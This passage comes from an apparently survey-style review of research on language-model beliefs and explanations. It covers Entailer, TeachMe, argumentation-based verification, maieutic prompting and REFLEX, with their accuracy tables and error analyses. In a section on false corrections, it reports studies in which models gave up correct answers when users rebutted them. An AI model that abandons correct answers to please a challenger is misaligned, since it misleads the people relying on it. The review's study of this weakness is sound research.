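The judges marked about 90% of Entailer's premises as correct. They were unsure about nearly all the others, and marked only one as incorrect. Every proof they saw was for a correct answer, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how often the model affirms false premises in proofs of wrong answers.

Even a proof with true premises and a correct conclusion can be bad. Another question was whether plants are the source of turkeys, tomatoes, cows or chickens. Entailer's proof for tomatoes was that plants are the source of food and that tomatoes are a kind of food. Since people eat turkeys, cows and chickens too, the same argument would work for every option.

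### Where the proofs go wrong

Tafjord and colleagues classified the 51 OpenBookQA questions that Entailer got wrong and the direct score got right. The earlier examples of cooking and strawberries come from this analysis.

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | 33% | Desert plants grow closer together, because scarce water forces plants to do so |
| Faulty question | 20% | More than one option is correct |
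| Near-repetition | 20% | One premise restates the hypothesis in slightly different words |
| Basic error of logic | 10% | New leaves begin to grow in the fall, because old leaves fall then and new leaves begin to grow |
| Backward inference | 9% | Cooking requires a fire, because it requires heat and fire can heat things |
| Overlooked exception | 8% | Strawberries have their seeds inside, because fruits often do |

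TeachMe lets users correct false premises like the one about desert plants. But bad reasoning caused 47% of these failures, compared with 33% for false premises, and a perfect check on the premises would not have prevented the failures caused by bad reasoning.

Entailer's scoring encourages premises that nearly repeat the statement being proved. A statement follows from a copy of itself, so the entailment score will be close to 1, and the copy will have about the same direct score as the original. Such a proof amounts to asking the model the same question twice, but it can outscore a more informative argument whose steps are less certain.

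False beliefs may be a bigger problem than the table suggests. Entailer got about 124 of the 500 questions wrong, so the direct score was also wrong on about 73 of those. The analysis leaves out these 73, on which the model seems most likely to have held a false belief.

Later tests confirm that models have trouble judging whether inferences are valid. *BaRDa* (Clark, Dalvi Mishra and Tafjord, 2023) contains 3,000 inferences, a third of them written by Entailer. GPT-4 classified 79.2% of the inferences correctly as valid or invalid, but only 42.1% of those that were invalid and made up entirely of true statements. An example is "armour is made of metal and metal conducts heat, so armour conducts electricity".

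Weir, Sanders and colleagues tested Entailer's model as a judge of inferences written by GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Only 27% of the inferences were good enough by their rubric. On science questions, Entailer's model scored 48 out of 100 on a measure that gives extra weight to not approving bad inferences. GPT-4 scored 44 with the simpler prompt from *BaRDa* and 59 with the full rubric. A much smaller model scored 66 after training on judgments GPT-4 made using the rubric, so a clear standard seems to have mattered more than model size.

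### How faithful and truthful the proofs are

Tafjord and colleagues present Entailer as the first system to produce multi-step proofs that are both faithful and truthful. The highest-scoring proof determines the answer, but it doesn't fully explain the choice, which also depends on the other answers' proofs scoring lower. For example, the proof about tomatoes doesn't show why the proof for chickens scored lower.

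The model affirms everything in these proofs except, in some cases, the answer. This matters in practice because when Kassner and colleagues ran the same model on three sets of questions, it denied the conclusion of 12% to 14% of the rules whose premises it affirmed.

The premises may also contradict one another, since Entailer scores each one separately. If the model affirms both that copper is magnetic and that copper is not magnetic, Entailer could use the first to prove that a magnet attracts a penny and the second to prove that it does not. Tafjord and colleagues acknowledge that what the model believes is then unclear, and that Entailer has no way to handle such contradictions. REFLEX, which Kassner and colleagues built on top of Entailer's model, tries to resolve them.

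A model may also affirm a statement in one context and deny it in another. *Is This Your Final Answer?* (2026) proposes treating a language model as a mixture of views, each with its own probability. Each prompt draws on one of these views, and the model supports a claim only to the extent that it gives the same answer across many contexts. Entailer queries the model about each premise only once, so on this account it samples just one of the model's views on that premise.

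### Versions with newer models

Many of Entailer's errors reflect the limits of a 2022 model, but nobody appears to have published a test of the same algorithm on models from 2025 or 2026. Such a test would not require special training. Kassner and colleagues suggest, but did not try, prompting a general-purpose model to explain a statement in two steps, then asking it whether each premise is true and whether the conclusion follows. The probabilities of "yes" and "no" would serve as scores.

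Some successors kept Entailer's search but took their premises from outside the model. Weir, Clark and Van Durme object that Entailer's proofs may rest on facts the model has made up. Their system, NELLIE, accepts a proof only if its premises follow from a collection of about 9,000 science facts or from the question itself. With a three-billion-parameter model, it got 71.4% of the EntailmentBank questions right, close to the 73.2% that Entailer got with a much larger model. The restriction makes the search harder, because NELLIE has to search hundreds or thousands of possible steps, compared with at most a couple of dozen for Entailer.

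Weir, Sanders and colleagues later built TreeWise, which uses ChatGPT to write the steps. It answered 79.2% of the EntailmentBank questions correctly using the science facts and 73.2% using Wikipedia. Its proofs are easier to trust than Entailer's because a reader can look up the sources, but they show what follows from Wikipedia rather than what ChatGPT believes.

In *From Models to Microtheories*, Weir, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2024) returned to the model's own statements. They had GPT-4 write facts to support the correct answers to 854 science questions. They reduced the resulting 20,561 facts to 8,722 by removing duplicates and facts that others implied, and looked for those that contributed most to TreeWise's proofs. Adding a selection of these to Wikipedia let TreeWise fully support up to 8% more answers. The method selects facts for being general and useful but, unlike Entailer,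 doesn't ask the model whether each one is true.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) kept that step but replaced the model's judgment of inferences with formal logic. The system runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and starts from reasoning the model has already written. It translates each step into logic and prompts the model for any missing premises. A solver checks that the step follows, and the model judges whether the premises are acceptable. In one example, the reasoning states that Charlie, born in 2005, is at most 18 in 2023. VeriCoT supplies the missing premise that someone's age is at most the current year minus their birth year, and the solver accepts the step.

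The solver deals with Entailer's most common kind of failure, but only 45.2% of arguments passed for puzzles with explicit rules, 25.3% for biomedical questions and 15.2% for tax law questions. Answers whose arguments passed were correct 84% to 94% of the time, compared with 76% to 81% for all answers. VeriCoT also lacks Entailer's kind of faithfulness, because the model chooses its answer before the checking begins.

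## TeachMe: people correct the false premises they find

Entailer displays the premises behind an answer, but a user who spots a false one can't correct it. TeachMe, which Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built around Entailer's model, lets the user correct the premise and stores the correction outside the model, in a list of ordinary English sentences. TeachMe searches this list for every new question, so a correction can also improve answers to future questions. The researchers intended it for a teacher who already knows the right answer and wants to find out why the system got it wrong.

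### Correcting the penny

In the penny dialogue, TeachMe's first wrong answer rests on the false premise that a penny is made of magnetic metal. Each premise has a link for marking it false, and boxes below the proof let the user type a premise that the next attempt must use. The user types that a penny is made of copper instead of marking the magnetic metal premise false.

TeachMe tries again and reaches the same wrong answer with a different proof. The new premises are that a penny is made of copper and that a magnet can attract copper. The second premise is false, and it was not in the first proof. The user marks it false, so TeachMe stores the opposite, that a magnet cannot attract copper. On the third attempt, TeachMe uses the two stored facts as premises and answers that a magnet cannot attract a penny.

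The user accepts this proof, and TeachMe records it so that it will give the same answer if someone repeats the question. The user then asks about a copper pan. TeachMe retrieves the fact about magnets and copper and answers correctly without more help.

Users can also object to an inference. In a later trial, TeachMe answered that migrating animals find locations with GPS satellites, because migrating animals need to find locations and GPS satellites can be used to find locations. Both premises are true, so the user marked the reasoning as bad, which blocks only that inference. The user then added that migrating animals have an internal magnetic compass, and TeachMe switched to the right answer, the planet's magnetic patterns.

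When no proof passes the model's checks, TeachMe lists the statements it considered, including those the model labelled false, and the user can overrule the labels. One user had to approve two statements that the model had rejected before TeachMe answered that a paw print in hard stones is an example of a fossil.

### From the memory to an answer

TeachMe runs a standard keyword search with the question and its answer options, and retrieves up to five stored sentences. It adds them to the model's prompt, which makes the model more likely to use them and less likely to contradict them. For each answer option, the model writes one proof starting with each retrieved sentence and one with no fixed beginning, so a question with four options and five retrieved sentences gets 24 proofs. The model checks and scores them much as in Entailer, and the highest-scoring proof decides the answer.

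The checks apply to stored facts too. One test question asked what a plant needs to benefit from rain. The right answer was xylem, and the memory contained the fact that xylem carries water from the roots to the leaves. The model wrote a good proof from this fact but gave the fact a truth score of only 0.045, so a bad proof for "dirt" won.

More often, storing a fact makes the model more likely to affirm it. When the model affirms that a magnet cannot attract copper, that sentence is already in its prompt, so its "yes" may be little more than repetition.

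### A simulated teacher

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues first tested TeachMe with a program in place of the user. The program went through 4,957 training questions from OpenBookQA. Whenever TeachMe got one wrong, the program stored the main fact from a human-written explanation of the right answer. TeachMe then answered 500 new questions with no further feedback. The researchers did the same with QuaRTz, after reshuffling it so that training and test questions could depend on the same facts.

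| Accuracy (%) | OpenBookQA | QuaRTz |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answers, no proofs | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| TeachMe, empty memory | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| TeachMe, after feedback | 77.0 | 75.9 |

These scores were within about a point of TeachMe's scores with the facts for every training question, although the program had given feedback on only some 25% to 30% of those questions. They were 1.8 points higher than the scores for the model's direct answers on each dataset. None of the tests gave the model the stored facts when it answered directly, so it is unclear how much the proofs contributed. The program also never examined a proof. The experiment therefore tests whether a relevant fact helps once it is in the memory, but not whether anyone can find the false premise that made the fact necessary.

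Feedback corrected 74 of the 500 OpenBookQA answers. The net gain was only 22, so it must also have made about 52 right answers wrong. The researchers examined 50 of the 74 improvements and found that 28 used a relevant fact. In ten others, the proof started from a fact that was only remotely related. For instance, a proof that a decaying log enriches the soil began with the fact that the mantle is a layer of the Earth. The remaining 12, about a quarter, had incoherent proofs. One was a proof that dunes are made of the same thing as castles, based on two premises about birds and rabbits living in forests and a third that restated the answer. The researchers count the ten remote cases as good reasoning and conclude that about three-quarters of the improvements were right for the right reasons. Without those ten, the figure is 56%.

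They also examined 50 questions on which feedback had failed to help:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the fact | 54% | TeachMe called a toad warm-blooded, although the memory included the fact that mammals are |
| The fact was not in the memory | 24% | An ice cube grows in sunlight, because plants need sunlight to grow |
| Bad reasoning | 12% | The moon has more gravity than the Earth, in a proof that also has the Earth as the heavier of the two |
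| Bad scoring | 10% | The rejected fact about xylem |

In a separate check, the five sentences retrieved included the right fact for only 51% of questions, and retrieving ten raised this to 59%. A search that matched meanings instead of words would probably do better. Adding facts is also risky, because irrelevant ones can support proofs of wrong answers. Accuracy dipped at one point as the memory grew.

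### Eight colleagues as teachers

To test TeachMe with real users, the researchers chose 31 OpenBookQA questions that depended on five facts and that it did badly on. Eight people from their institute each taught it with five of these questions, one per fact, all of which it had got wrong. The other 26 were the test questions. Teaching took 19 minutes on average and raised accuracy on the five questions to 97%. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 38% to 55%. Of the 208 test answers (26 per user), 41 changed from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong.

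One of the seven was about which animal uses gills to breathe. TeachMe had correctly chosen salmon, but a faulty proof for penguins scored almost as high. After the teaching, it retrieved a user's statement that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. This has nothing to do with gills, but adding it to the prompt shifted the scores slightly, and TeachMe chose penguins instead.

The experiment shows that people who know the right answers can usually repair a wrong one, and that the repair can carry over to other questions about the same fact. It can't show how large the benefit would normally be. All eight users taught the same five facts and faced the same 26 questions, so the 208 answers are far from independent. The experiment also didn't compare the dialogue with simply typing in the five facts, which might have worked as well. Only 12% of the users' actions marked a premise as false,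 while 61% supplied a new fact. Some of those new facts, like the one about copper pennies, replaced a false premise, but much of the teaching filled gaps.

The choice of hard questions also inflates the gain, because a system with few right answers has little to lose. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a simple rule for a related case, in which a user questions a model's answer without giving a reason:

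change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the accuracy at the start, c is the share of wrong answers that become right, and k is the share of right answers that become wrong. Accuracy rises only if a is below c / (c + k). The same arithmetic applies to TeachMe's answers before and after teaching:

| Test | Accuracy at start | Wrong answers put right | Right answers made wrong | Break-even accuracy |
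|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated teacher, OpenBookQA | 72.6% | 74 of 137 (54%) | about 52 of 363 (14%) | 79% |
| Eight colleagues | 38% | 41 of 128 (32%) | 7 of 80 (9%) | 79% |

If the colleagues' rates had applied to a system that started at 72.6%, the gain would have been between two and three points instead of 17. A system that started above 79% would have scored lower after teaching. A stronger model would have different rates, and might lose a smaller share of its right answers to distracting facts, but it would also start with more right answers that could be lost.

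### What happens when the correction is wrong

A correction in TeachMe changes the prompt and leaves the model unchanged. If the search of the memory misses the correction, the old belief returns. But a user can delete a bad correction with one click, and the memory can still be used after the model is replaced. Tablan and Taylor (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, kept lessons from feedback in an external store and found that Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 each did better with the store the other had built.

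The memory can also go wrong in ways that the model's own knowledge can't, because different users may store contradictory facts, or one user may store something that holds only in a particular case. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggest using a system like BeliefBank to find such conflicts. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a newer memory system that tries to avoid permanently storing corrections that matter only for the current task.

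A model that accepts true corrections may also accept false ones. If a user told TeachMe that pennies are made of steel, the system would store that sentence, retrieve it and build proofs from it as it would with a true one. The only safeguard is the model's own truth check, which the stored sentence also influences. Neither experiment tested false corrections.

Newer models often accept mistaken corrections. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) challenged three open models with rebuttals of their correct answers to mathematical and medical questions, and the models gave up those answers between 43% and 68% of the time. Making a model more resistant to challenges is not an obvious solution. When Lee altered the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, so that it never abandoned a right answer when challenged, the share of wrong answers it corrected fell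 from 13.8% to 1.5%.

Giving the model more room to reason helped more. When Qwen3-4B could write only a short reply before answering again, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With a longer reply, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. Lee's challenges contained no facts to assess, so the result may not carry over to a correction like "a penny is made of copper". But it suggests that a model should reason about a correction before accepting it. TeachMe's model could not do this because it gave only a single true-or-false score.

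### Changing the weight of an argument

In TeachMe, even a true and relevant correction has unpredictable effects, because it works through the prompt. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, avoid this by letting people edit numbers in a fixed calculation. In the simplest version of their system, a model writes one argument for a claim and one against it, and gives each a strength between 0 and 1. If s is the strength of the supporting argument, t that of the attacking one and b a starting value for the claim, the result is:

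- b + (1 − b)(s − t), if the support is stronger
- b − b(t − s), if the attack is stronger

The system labels the claim true if the result is above 0.5. In one example, it wrongly rejected a claim because of an attacking argument with a strength of 0.9. A user who noticed the bad reasoning in that argument could reverse the verdict by lowering the argument's strength to 0.5. If b were 0.5 and s were 0.7, this change would raise the result from 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6.

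Freedman and colleagues prove that strengthening a supporting argument can never weaken the claim, and strengthening an attacking one can never make it stronger. An irrelevant edit can't accidentally flip the result the way the fact about magnetic patterns did in TeachMe. The method was about as accurate as ordinary prompting. On claims based on medical exam questions, for example, GPT-4o scored 85% when asked directly and 83% with the best version of the method.

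The guarantee covers only the direction of a change, not whether the change is right. A user who weakens a sound argument will push the verdict the wrong way just as reliably. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) acknowledges this risk for such systems and suggests restricting who can contribute or giving trusted users more weight. Argument strengths are also harder to dispute than TeachMe's premises, because a single number covers both whether an argument is true and how well it supports the claim.

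These edits affect only the claim at hand. In *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) made edits carry over to other cases. They had a model write general arguments for and against nine treatments for glioblastoma, a brain tumour, with conditions for when each argument applies. In one case, the system ranked two unsuitable treatments above a suitable one. They adjusted the strengths of some arguments about radiotherapy and clarified two definitions that affected surgery. Across all 360 invented patients, the share of recommendations that matched rules approved by an oncologist rose from 80% to 88%.

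That is a large effect for one round of corrections, but the researchers had deliberately picked a version with room for improvement. The same model scored 88% without any arguments when asked directly about each patient. The researchers also made the corrections themselves and have not yet tested the system with users. A wrong correction would also affect every later patient who met the condition.

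### Whether people notice a false premise

TeachMe's users always knew when to look for a mistake because they knew the right answers. Someone asking a question to learn the answer wouldn't know when to look.

The layout of an explanation can make errors easier to find. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 students to check solutions to school maths problems. Students who saw plain text identified the faulty step 66% of the time, and those who saw a graph of connected steps did so 85% of the time. This is encouraging for proof trees, although the graph also came with colour coding and a summary of the problem. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so the students had good reason to be suspicious. They could also check the arithmetic themselves, whereas a reader can't check a premise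 about what pennies are made of from the proof alone.

People are less alert when they see only one explanation and have no particular reason to doubt it. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one explanation of a moral judgment about a pictured scene. When the explanation included an invented detail, 66% reported an error. The figure was 69% when the explanation contradicted itself, but only 39% when it left out a necessary step, and 16% when it was sound. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had seen a sound explanation. Confident wording made errors harder to spot. Proofs that spell out all their premises should help with missing steps, but a false premise about the world is harder to check than an invented detail about a picture.

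*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) comes closest to testing users who can't check the facts. Its participants had a high-school education and judged answers to hard science and maths questions from an Indian entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answers accepted 61% of the right ones and about 53% of the wrong ones. An explanation arguing for the answer raised acceptance of both, to 75% and 58%. People who saw arguments for and against accepted 68% of the right answers and 47% of the wrong ones. Each group had 25 people, and even the best groups judged only 60% of the answers correctly.

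TeachMe displays only the winning proof, so its explanation is one-sided. It has usually generated proofs for the other answers too, and showing the best of these might help an uninformed user notice that something is wrong.

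## Maieutic prompting: explaining both answers and keeping what survives

TeachMe writes proofs for competing answers and picks the one with the highest score, without checking whether the premises of different proofs contradict one another. Maieutic prompting uses such contradictions to choose an answer. It prompts a model to explain why a statement is true and why it is false, tests whether the model sticks to each explanation, and uses a weighted MaxSAT solver to find the answer that best fits the results. The name refers to Socrates, who questioned people to expose contradictions in their beliefs.

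Jung, Qin and colleagues developed the method in *Maieutic Prompting* (2022) after finding that GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, contradicted itself on simple questions. It labelled both "One is a number that comes before zero" and "One is a number that comes after zero" as true. Under Entailer's definition, both would count as beliefs, so either could serve as a premise.

Asking for an explanation first did not solve the problem. Jung and colleagues prompted GPT-3 to explain and then answer 100 true-or-false questions and found three kinds of error, which sometimes overlapped. In 41% of cases, the explanation did not lead to the answer. For instance, GPT-3 wrote that smoke is a result of fire, then concluded that "smoke is not the source of fire" is false. In 33%, it gave the same answer to a statement and its opposite. In 35%, it rejected its own explanation. For example,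 it answered that butterflies do not fly with three wings, explaining that they have four. When asked whether they have four wings, it said no, explaining that they have two on each side.

### Growing the tree

The method starts with a statement such as "War cannot have a tie". The prompt gives six worked examples, then the statement followed by "True, because", and the model completes the sentence. A second prompt ends with "False, because" instead. Jung and colleagues reason that supplying the answer brings out explanations the model would not otherwise have written, and makes them more specific.

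Welleck (2022) goes through this example in *Maeutic Prompting*, a talk on the method by one of its developers. GPT-3's explanation for "true" was that wars always have a victor and a loser. Its explanation for "false" was that there have been many wars where no victor was declared. Neither explanation is strong evidence yet, since the model had to write one for each answer.

Next, the system asks the model whether each explanation is true and whether its negation is true. It can form the negation by adding "It is wrong to say that" to the front of the explanation. If the model labels one true and the other false, the explanation is "logically integral", even if the explanation is the one labeled false. GPT-3 affirmed both "wars always have a victor and a loser" and "wars do not always have a victor and a loser", so that explanation failed.

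An explanation that fails the test becomes a new statement to explain. The model explains why it might be true that wars always have a victor and a loser, and why it might be false (for example, because "there can be cases where the loser is not clear"). An explanation that passes ends its branch. In the main experiments, the tree has at most two levels. The model writes three explanations for each answer at the first level, then one for and one against each failed explanation at the second, for a maximum of 6 + 12 = 18 explanations. The system then prunes any branch whose last statement still fails the test.

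The negation test catches a model that answers "yes" to everything, which Entailer's single question can't do, but it misses a false statement that the model consistently treats as true. A model that answers "true" to "a penny is made of steel" and "false" to its negation passes. So would a model that had only learned to answer "false" whenever a sentence begins with "It is wrong to say that".

### Working out the answer

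Each statement at the end of a branch gets a belief weight:

belief weight = (p − n) / (p + n)

Here p is the probability that the model answers "true" to the statement, and n is the probability that it answers "true" to the negation. The two come from separate questions, so they need not add up to 1. If p is 0.9 and n is 0.2, the weight is 0.7 / 1.1 ≈ 0.64. If the model rejects the statement, n is larger than p and the formula gives a negative number. Its absolute value is presumably the weight for labelling the statement false.

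Only the ends of branches have belief weights, so the model's direct answer to the original question has no weight and the explanations alone determine the result. In that respect the method is as faithful as Entailer.

The solver also needs rules that connect the statements. One way to get them is from the model that wrote the explanations:

consistency weight = r / (r + s)

Here r is the probability that the model writes the explanation after the answer it was meant to support, and s is the probability that the model writes it after the opposite answer. In one of the paper's examples, the model rejects the statement that Captain Kirk is part of Star Wars, with the explanation that he is a character in Star Trek. If it were three times as likely to write this explanation after "False, because" as after "True, because", the rule "if Kirk is a Star Trek character, he is not part of Star Wars"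 would have a weight of 0.75.

This weight applies only to the link between an explanation and the statement directly above it. For their main results, Jung and colleagues replaced these rules with the predictions of an outside entailment classifier, much as ConCoRD does. The classifier is RoBERTa, a small model further trained on sentence pairs labelled by people. It compares every pair of statements in the tree, and each implication or contradiction it finds becomes a rule with a weight of 1.

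The solver then works as in BeliefBank, except that it adds up the weights of the satisfied constraints and so searches for the labelling with the highest total instead of the lowest.

The war example has four statements:

- Q: war cannot have a tie
- A: wars always have a victor and a loser
- B: there have been many wars where no victor was declared
- C: there can be cases where the loser is not clear

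In the paper's illustration, B has a belief weight of 0.92 and C has 0.98. A has none because it failed the negation test. The rules "A implies Q" and "B implies not Q" each have a weight of 1. Suppose a third rule, "C implies not A", also has a weight of 1.

| Q | A | B | C | What breaks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | true | nothing | 4.90 |
| true | false | false | true | the belief in B | 3.98 |
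| true | false | true | true | the rule from B to Q | 3.90 |
| true | true | false | false | the beliefs in B and C | 3.00 |
| false | true | true | true | the rules from A to Q and from C to A | 2.90 |

Every other combination also scores below 4, so the solver labels "war cannot have a tie" false, which is correct.

This case is easy because the only explanation for the wrong answer had already failed the test. In a fuller version of the tree, GPT-3 also gave another explanation for "true", that for one side to win a war, the other side must lose. Suppose this explanation has a belief weight of 0.95 and the classifier labels it as implying Q. The solver would then lose 0.92 by giving up B and 0.95 by giving up the new explanation, so it would give up B and choose the wrong answer.

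A second explanation on the other side would prevent this. GPT-3 also wrote that the Korean War ended in an armistice, with neither side able to claim victory. If that explanation has a weight of 0.9, answering "true" means giving up a total weight of 1.82 instead of 0.92. In the published example, the solver answered "false" and labelled the whole case for "true" as false, including the statement that the other side must lose, which is correct but has no bearing on whether a war can end in a tie.

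### Accuracy

Jung and colleagues tested the method on three sets of true-or-false questions. Com2Sense and CSQA 2.0 contain common-sense questions designed to mislead a model. CREAK's questions, such as whether Harry Potter can teach someone to fly on a broomstick, combine common sense with facts about particular people and things.

The researchers compared maieutic prompting with other ways of prompting the same version of GPT-3. Chain of thought uses one explanation, and self-consistency takes a majority vote over 20. Generated knowledge prompting has the model write 20 relevant statements before it answers. The last column covers a separate set of CREAK questions, in which each statement has a similarly worded partner with the opposite answer.

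| Accuracy (%) | Com2Sense | CSQA 2.0 | CREAK | CREAK, paired questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.1 | 54.1 | 60.3 | 55.2 |
| Chain of thought | 61.6 | 59.6 | 64.8 | 59.4 |
| Self-consistency | 61.4 | 60.8 | 70.5 | 64.8 |
| Generated knowledge | 61.8 | 59.7 | 75.4 | 68.2 |
| Maieutic prompting | 72.5 | 69.5 | 85.2 | 77.4 |

These large gains bring GPT-3 close to models trained on each task. An 11-billion-parameter version of T5 scored 77.2% on Com2Sense and 89.5% on CREAK after such training. The number of explanations can't account for the gains, since two of the other methods used more. Maieutic prompting does need extra queries, though, because the model must also answer a short question about each explanation and another about its negation, which adds up to 36 questions to the 18 explanations.

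Jung and colleagues say that maieutic prompting's lead widens on paired questions, which is true only of its lead over trained models. The large T5 model fell to 75.2% on the paired CREAK questions, behind maieutic prompting. The lead over other prompting methods shrank slightly, for example from 14.7 to 12.6 points over self-consistency.

Com2Sense gives better evidence of consistency, because its stricter score counts a pair only if both answers are right. Maieutic prompting got 75.0% of the individual test questions right and 68.7% of the pairs. If its mistakes had been independent, it would have got only about 56% of the pairs right (0.75 × 0.75). UnifiedQA, a trained model with three billion parameters, got 71.3% of the questions and 51.3% of the pairs, almost exactly as expected if its mistakes were independent. Jung and colleagues don't report the pair score for the other prompting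 methods, so it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the tree and how much from GPT-3.

### Where the gain comes from

To find out which parts mattered, Jung and colleagues changed one at a time and measured accuracy on Com2Sense:

| Version | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 72.5 |
| The model explains without being given an answer | 68.4 |
| The model's consistency weights replace the classifier | 65.6 |
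| One explanation per answer at the first level instead of three | 62.4 |
| One level instead of two | 61.3 |

The full method beats chain of thought by 10.9 points. Without the outside classifier, the lead is 4.0 points, so the classifier accounts for 6.9 points, or nearly two-thirds of the full lead. The full method beats GPT-3's direct answers by 14.4 points, and the classifier's 6.9 points are just under half of that.

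However, the classifier helps little without a deeper tree. With only one level, the method did no better than chain of thought, apparently even with the classifier. A second level may produce a statement that passes the negation test when the first level has not, and it gives the classifier more statements to compare. Adding a third level did not help, nor did using five or ten explanations per answer. Jung and colleagues suggest that deeper explanations drift off topic and that additional ones repeat earlier ones.

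These results suggest that GPT-3's judgments contained useful information that it didn't use when it answered directly, but that it was poor at recognising which of its statements conflicted. The classifier, which was trained on human labels, identified those conflicts. Jung and colleagues call their method unsupervised because it needs no training on the questions themselves, but the term better fits the version without the classifier.

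The negation test's contribution is harder to judge. No version kept the explanations that failed it, and the one-level version changed both the size of the tree and the chance to replace failed explanations. A direct comparison would have kept everything else the same and weighted each statement by its ordinary probability of being true.

### How many surviving explanations are true

Jung and colleagues had six specialists in language technology examine the explanations that the solver labelled true for 100 questions from CSQA 2.0, half of which the method had answered correctly. The specialists judged every surviving explanation factual in 64.7% of cases when the answer was right and in 42.7% when it was wrong. They agreed with one another fairly well (Krippendorff's alpha = 0.64).

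Some of the wrong answers came from questions with no clear answer. For example, the official label for the statement that football's top division almost always contains the same clubs was "true", but the method answered "false" because many teams move between divisions from year to year. A reader might well accept that argument. In cases like this, the explanations show why the method's answer differs from the official one, which the answer alone would not.

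More worryingly, when the answer was correct, at least one surviving explanation was not factual in more than a third of cases. The solver selects statements that fit together, and a false statement can fit with a correct answer. Anyone using the surviving explanations as premises would still have to check them.

### Whether it would help newer models

Recent models still have trouble with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) inserted "not" into questions that models had answered correctly. A model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" might still answer "Madrid". GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its original answer 52% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 about 40%. These were open questions, some about pictures, so the figures don't show how often the models would affirm both a statement and its negation.

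Yoon and colleagues also found that open models repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. If the same happened with true-or-false statements, the negation test would discard some of the facts in which a model is most confident. A model can also fail the test even though it has the relevant information. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that open models have internal components that process negation correctly, but that later components favour a shortcut and produce the wrong answer. Disabling those later components greatly improved accuracy.

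The strongest models can handle negation well when the prompt specifies what "not" means. Depending on the rule system, it can mean that a claim is false or only that it can't be proved. Each puzzle in *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026) specified one of four such readings. Two frontier models got every puzzle in the main test right, while the best open model scored between 59% and 74%, depending on the reading. The puzzles tested reasoning from given rules, so a perfect score doesn't mean a model's factual judgments would pass the negation test.

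Nobody appears to have published a test of maieutic prompting on a model trained to reason before it answers. In the closest recent work, *ART* (Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a model writes arguments for and against a claim, and a judge compares their strength in pairs. It has no negation test. When four smaller models judged their own arguments, accuracy was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than when they answered directly. When a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, was the judge, accuracy rose in 11 of the 12 tests (four models on three datasets), and the average gain across all 12 was about eight points.

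Much of that gain probably came from what the larger model knew. Llama 3.3 70B scored higher when asked directly than any of the smaller models did with its help. Arguing both sides also made the larger model less accurate. On StrategyQA, whose questions require combining several facts, it scored 81.0% directly, 82.4% with chain of thought and 75.8% when it wrote and judged arguments. Adding a second level of arguments lowered its score to 58.2%, although doing so had raised GPT-3's accuracy on Com2Sense by about 11 points. The results differ possibly because maieutic prompting adds a second level only where the model's judgment is unstable, while Wadhwa and colleagues added it everywhere.

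Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, found a similar pattern with Qwen3-8B, a small open model that had to label claims true, false or uncertain. It was right 63.5% of the time when asked directly and 58.5% when it wrote arguments and scored their strength itself. Its scores added just three points to the 55.5% it reached when every argument had the same strength. A scorer trained on claims with known answers raised accuracy to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% Qwen3-8B reached when trained to label claims directly.

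## REFLEX: a graph of beliefs repaired by a constraint solver

Entailer accepts premises that may contradict one another, and maieutic prompting relies on an outside classifier to detect contradictions. REFLEX, the system in *Language Models with Rationality*, is meant to avoid both weaknesses. It uses a belief graph, a network of statements that Entailer's model has labelled true or false, joined by rules that constrain the labels. Kassner and colleagues had the same model write and check the rules, then used a weighted MaxSAT solver to reconcile the labels.

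### Building the graph

One of the paper's questions is whether a giraffe or a spider gives live birth. When asked about each animal separately, the model said yes to both and was more confident about the spider. REFLEX builds one graph for the whole question, so that evidence about one option can affect the other. It starts with "giraffes give live birth" and "spiders give live birth", and does three things with each statement:

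- It asks the model whether the statement is true and records the label and the model's confidence.
- It adds the statement's negation, such as "spiders do not give live birth", and a rule that exactly one of the two should be true. A small separate model writes the negations.
- It has the model write premises for the statement, such as "mammals give live birth" and "a giraffe is a mammal", and score the inference. The premises and conclusion become a rule.

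REFLEX repeats these steps for every premise and every negation, up to five levels deep. Finally, it adds a constraint on the answer options. The solver must make at least one option true, and each pair of true options adds a penalty. On average, a question's graph has more than 350 nodes and 80 constraints.

REFLEX keeps premises that Entailer would discard because of their low scores. It labels them false but still searches for support for them, so the solver can later change the label. Its rules can also have several premises, whereas each explanation in maieutic prompting has to support or undermine a statement on its own.

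REFLEX makes many calls to the model, each taking about two seconds. Kassner and colleagues estimate that a question takes about ten seconds if calls at the same depth run in parallel, and several minutes if they run one at a time. The solver takes less than a millisecond.

### The giraffe and the spider

As in BeliefBank, the solver searches for the labels with the lowest total penalty, which is the model's confidence in each label the solver flips plus the weight of each rule the labels break.

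Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives these answers:

- "giraffes give live birth": true, 0.7
- "spiders give live birth": true, 0.8
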